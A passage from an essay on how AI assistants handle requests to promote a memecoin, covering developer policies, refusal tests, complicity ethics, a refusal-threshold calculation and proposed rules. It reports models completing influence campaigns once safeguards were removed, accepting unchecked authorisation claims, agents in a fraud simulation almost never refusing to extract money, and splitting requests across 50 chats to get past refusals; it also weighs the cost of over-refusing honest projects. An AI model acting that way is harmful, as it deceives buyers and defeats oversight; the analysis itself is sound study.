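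It is also unclear whether the rules cover undisclosed paid posts. Suppose an influencer asks for a post that praises the dog token without mentioning the project's $5,000 payment. The account is real, so rules about fake accounts don't apply. Anthropic forbids concealing the sponsorship of messages intended to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". "Decision-makers" may mean people with public responsibilities, not anyone deciding whether to buy a memecoin. But the influencer is also trying to shape public opinion of the token, so the more natural reading is that the rule applies. To prohibit the post, OpenAI and Google would have to treat the omission as a form of deceit.

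OpenAI's rules on politics make its general wording harder to interpret. An OpenAI help page prohibits fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake comments and "other astroturfed activity" in political campaigning. A fake testimonial for a token is still deceit, so a promoter would have only a weak argument that OpenAI would have named these things in its general policy if it wanted to forbid them everywhere. Still, listing them there would make the policy clearer to a user who doesn't think of a few fake fans as fraud.

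Google's rule about human authorship may not cover an invented buyer's comment, which doesn't usually state that a human wrote it, although readers will assume so. If leaving that assumption uncorrected is enough to break the rule, an honest owner who uses AI to polish a post may break it too. The words "in order to deceive" probably protect the honest owner, but they make the rule depend on intent, which the company usually has to infer.

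Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies barely cover the volunteer kit. Anthropic forbids circumventing other platforms' terms, so a kit that offers supporters prizes for posting 20 replies each could break its policy by helping people break X's terms. An ordinary kit with sample posts wouldn't. OpenAI doesn't define gambling. Many traders call a memecoin a bet, but if OpenAI took that literally, its gambling rule would forbid help with even a plain announcement.

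### How often models refuse

A policy describes what customers may do, but tests are needed to find out what a model will write. The most relevant published results concern politics. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how Anthropic's models responded to 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately, by declining harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones, 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Including legitimate requests makes the test much more useful, since a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

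The models did less well in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated people working step by step towards an influence operation with fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. But an operator who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an operator who made 12 attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic may notice them and close the account.

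Anthropic also tested whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test's design, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and other obstacles, and a scenario that used astroturfing to suppress votes. With their usual training and safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure ability, only Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks.

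Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This matters for community management, where a user can easily write that "all 50 people have agreed to this".

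A company ran these tests on its own models, but outside researchers have tried a similar approach in another field. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. All the models could help with fraud or junk science to some extent, and versions of Claude were the most resistant to repeated requests. A similar range of requests about token promotion would show where a model stops helping.

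Fake reviews are closer to the subject, but there is little evidence on refusals. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) used a ChatGPT model to write fake product reviews, so the model evidently complied in that setting. The study tested whether people and other models could detect the reviews and did not measure refusal rates.

*FinVault* (2026) tests the safety of AI agents in finance. One set of its instructions forbids an agent from helping with any market manipulation, including wash trading, even if the user calls the request internal testing. The agent must refuse, alert a human and record the event. The instructions cover fake trades but don't address fake supporters.

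None of these tests involved requests for token hype, so the political results may not apply to it. Developers have trained their models to be careful about elections, whereas a request for 50 jokes about a dog can look harmless. In a 2025 fraud simulation by Ren and colleagues, the agents almost never refused instructions to get money from other users. Those models were older, and the simulated setting may have affected their behavior.

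### How responsible is the helper?

A promoter who posts 50 fake comments is responsible for deceiving readers. How much blame falls on whoever wrote the comments is a question of complicity, which philosophers and courts have discussed mainly with human helpers in mind. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on, among other things, how bad the main wrong is, what the helper knew, and how much the help contributed.

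Two American conspiracy cases show how goods can reveal a buyer's purpose. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of convictions of people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. It held that knowing the goods would be used for illegal spirits didn't by itself make the suppliers part of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could use. Unlike sugar, which has many ordinary uses, morphine was tightly restricted, and the quantity sold made an innocent explanation hard to believe.

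A request for one enthusiastic post is like the sugar. A dishonest person could misuse the post, but so many honest people want one that the request is little evidence of bad intent. A request for fifty invented buyers is more like the morphine, because there are few honest reasons to make it. The comparison is limited because both cases were about criminal conspiracy and fake comments do much less harm than morphine. But it explains why a helper can't always claim ignorance just because the customer didn't state a purpose.

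Requests also differ in how much the AI system would contribute. An assistant that writes 50 slogans saves a promoter very little, because anyone can write them by hand in an hour. An agent that chats with hundreds of newcomers under five names does work that the promoter might otherwise be unable to afford. It also takes part in the deception directly, by talking to the people being deceived.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, whatever difference their own part makes. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. On this view, the existence of 49 other fake buyers doesn't excuse an assistant for knowingly creating another.

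The replaceability defence is that refusing achieves nothing because the promoter will use another model. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who looks only at outcomes may conclude that George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be the one doing the work.

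A refusal prevents less harm if the promoter can get the same help from another model. But if every developer used that as an excuse to accept, promoters would always have a willing supplier. Promoters also often can't fully replace the help they were refused. Another model may be worse or take time to set up, and some promoters will give up.

Whether a language model can deserve blame is a separate and much harder question, but the people who build and deploy it certainly can. Unlike George, they decide how to answer the same request from many people at once. They will never know what most of those people intend, so they have to consider who is likely to ask and how each answer would affect the whole group.

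### Two kinds of mistake

An assistant can wrongly refuse an honest project or wrongly supply a fake crowd. Let p be the chance that the person asking plans a fake crowd, h the harm of helping such a person, and c the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing does less damage on average when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (c + h).

If a fake crowd does four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the assistant should refuse when the chance that the user is planning one is above 20%. Suppose that one in 20 people who want help promoting a token plan a fake crowd, and that 40% of them would ask for ten variants, compared with 20% of honest users. A request for ten variants then has about a 10% chance of coming from a dishonest user, so the assistant should help. If 30% of dishonest users would ask for 50 comments in different voices, compared with one honest user in 1,000,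 the chance is 94%, so the assistant should refuse.

If three-quarters of refused users can easily get the same help elsewhere, the threshold stays at 20%, because refusing an honest user and helping a dishonest one both do three-quarters less harm. But dishonest users may be more persistent. If three-quarters of them find a substitute and honest users don't, the threshold rises to 50%, which is still well below 94%.

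These numbers are invented, and changing them could change the verdict on requests for ten variants. If a third of the people asking planned to fake a crowd, half of the requests for ten variants would come from them. Asking a short question would then be better than refusing everyone, especially since ten drafts help a dishonest user so little.

The harm of refusing honest projects is easy to underestimate because those projects don't appear in reports of misuse. A large project can hire an agency, but a two-person memecoin team with limited English may depend on an assistant for its announcements, translations and rules. Such teams already compete with projects that buy fake supporters, so refusing to help them makes the competition even less fair.

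An assistant shouldn't treat a labelled memecoin announcement as fraud, because its readers at least know who is trying to sell them the token. But buyers who arrive late lose money as a group, so even honest promotion draws people into a bad bet. That is a good reason for the assistant to leave out promises of profit and to mention the risk.

### Judging one request at a time

If an assistant refuses to write 50 comments, the user can open 50 separate chats and ask for one in each. Every request will look innocent. An assistant that judges only the current conversation can't tell this user from 50 people who each want help with their own post.

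The finished text often won't help either. For the second study in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, researchers showed seven leading models the same 50 reviews, one at a time, and asked whether each was human-written or AI-generated. The paper concludes that neither people nor machines could tell the two kinds apart. Even if they could, the answer wouldn't show whether the person posting was honest.

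Developers can look for patterns across an account instead. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure covers all violations, so it doesn't show how many involved fake fans. Monitoring accounts also means examining more of what honest customers write, and it fails if the promoter spreads the work over several companies or uses an open model.

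No single party can see a whole campaign. The developer can see that one customer asked for 50 posts but not where they went, while X can see 50 accounts posting from the same device but not who wrote the posts. An assistant's refusal is therefore one safeguard among several, and it is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every promoter. The assistant also shouldn't treat every customer as a suspect to make up for what it can't see.

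### Three possible rules

The simplest rule, refusing all token promotion, would be easy to explain and would prevent some losses, but it would block an honest drawing contest along with posts from fake buyers. It would also be hard to apply, since "trading opens at noon" is both useful information and promotion. OpenAI once had a similarly broad rule for social media posts. The history at the end of its current policy records a 2021 clarification that "Tweet and Instagram generators" weren't allowed, but the policy no longer contains such a general ban.

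A second rule is to refuse only when the user states that they intend to deceive. This respects users and avoids guesswork, but it mainly catches people who are careless or unusually frank. A promoter can get posts from 50 invented buyers by not mentioning the intent, and most would learn to do so after a few refusals.

The third rule is to ask who will appear to be speaking, and whether that person really will be. The table compares the three.

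| Request | Refuse all promotion | Refuse only stated deception | Ask who will appear to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post for the user's account | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Ten variants to choose from | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Volunteer message kit | Refuse | Help | Help, and suggest disclosures |
| 50 comments in different voices | Refuse | Help | Refuse unless there is an honest use |
| Replies as satisfied buyers | Refuse | Help unless the user says they are invented | Refuse unless the buyers are real |
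| Agent running several personas | Refuse | Help unless the user says they will pass for real people | Refuse unless each account is labelled |

The third rule fits the reason for objecting to fake crowds because it depends on what readers will believe about the speakers. The assistant should ask about this when the answer could change what it does. For a single post, the answer is usually obvious, and asking would only annoy people. Some models already do something like this. In its description of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model tends to raise concerns earlier than its predecessor, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work.

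A dishonest user can lie in reply, but the assistant can limit the damage by giving help that suits the honest version of the request. If someone claims to have 50 volunteers, the assistant can write a fact sheet and three sample posts that disclose that the poster owns the token. Real volunteers can adapt them to their own experience. A promoter with 50 fake accounts would still have to invent the people and remove the disclosures, so these materials are much less useful to them than 50 finished comments.

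Even when a post comes from the person it names, the assistant must consider whether it is honest about payments and facts. The influencer with the hidden $5,000 payment really is the person speaking, but readers also need to know what the influencer stands to gain. A founder who writes under their own name can still lie about an audit.

### Changing the speaker or adding a disclosure

A refusal is more useful when the AI system also offers to do an honest version of the job. Often the user can keep most of the content and change only who says it, or what readers are told about that person.

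| Request to refuse | Version to accept |
|---|---|
| 50 comments from invented fans | A message kit for real owners, who write their own comments and say they own the token |
| Replies from invented satisfied buyers | An invitation to real buyers to describe their experience, good or bad, with any reward disclosed |
| An influencer's post that hides a fee | The same post, starting with "Paid ad" and giving the amount |
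| A newcomer's question, planted by a moderator | The same question and answer, posted by the moderator as a common question |
| A founder's secret fan account | The same account, with the founder named in the profile |
| An agent posing as five fans | One labelled bot that answers questions for the project |

A planted question is the clearest case where only the speaker needs to change. The moderator can post the same words openly as a moderator instead of posing as a newcomer.

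The influencer's post is the clearest case of disclosure. The person, the account and the praise are unchanged, but followers can now consider the payment when they judge the praise. Other legal requirements may still apply, such as getting the post approved in the UK, and the assistant should mention this if the influencer has followers there.

Disclosure is less useful when a user requests 50 comments from invented fans. The assistant could make the comments honest by labeling each one "written by the project", but few promoters would want that, and a single announcement would give readers the same information. A user who wants the comments only if readers can't tell who wrote them is trying to deceive those readers.

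Disclosing the payment and naming the right speaker do not make a false claim about the token acceptable. "Paid ad: this coin is guaranteed to double by Friday" does both, but nobody can guarantee the price. The assistant should decline to write that sentence for anyone, and can offer to describe the dog instead.
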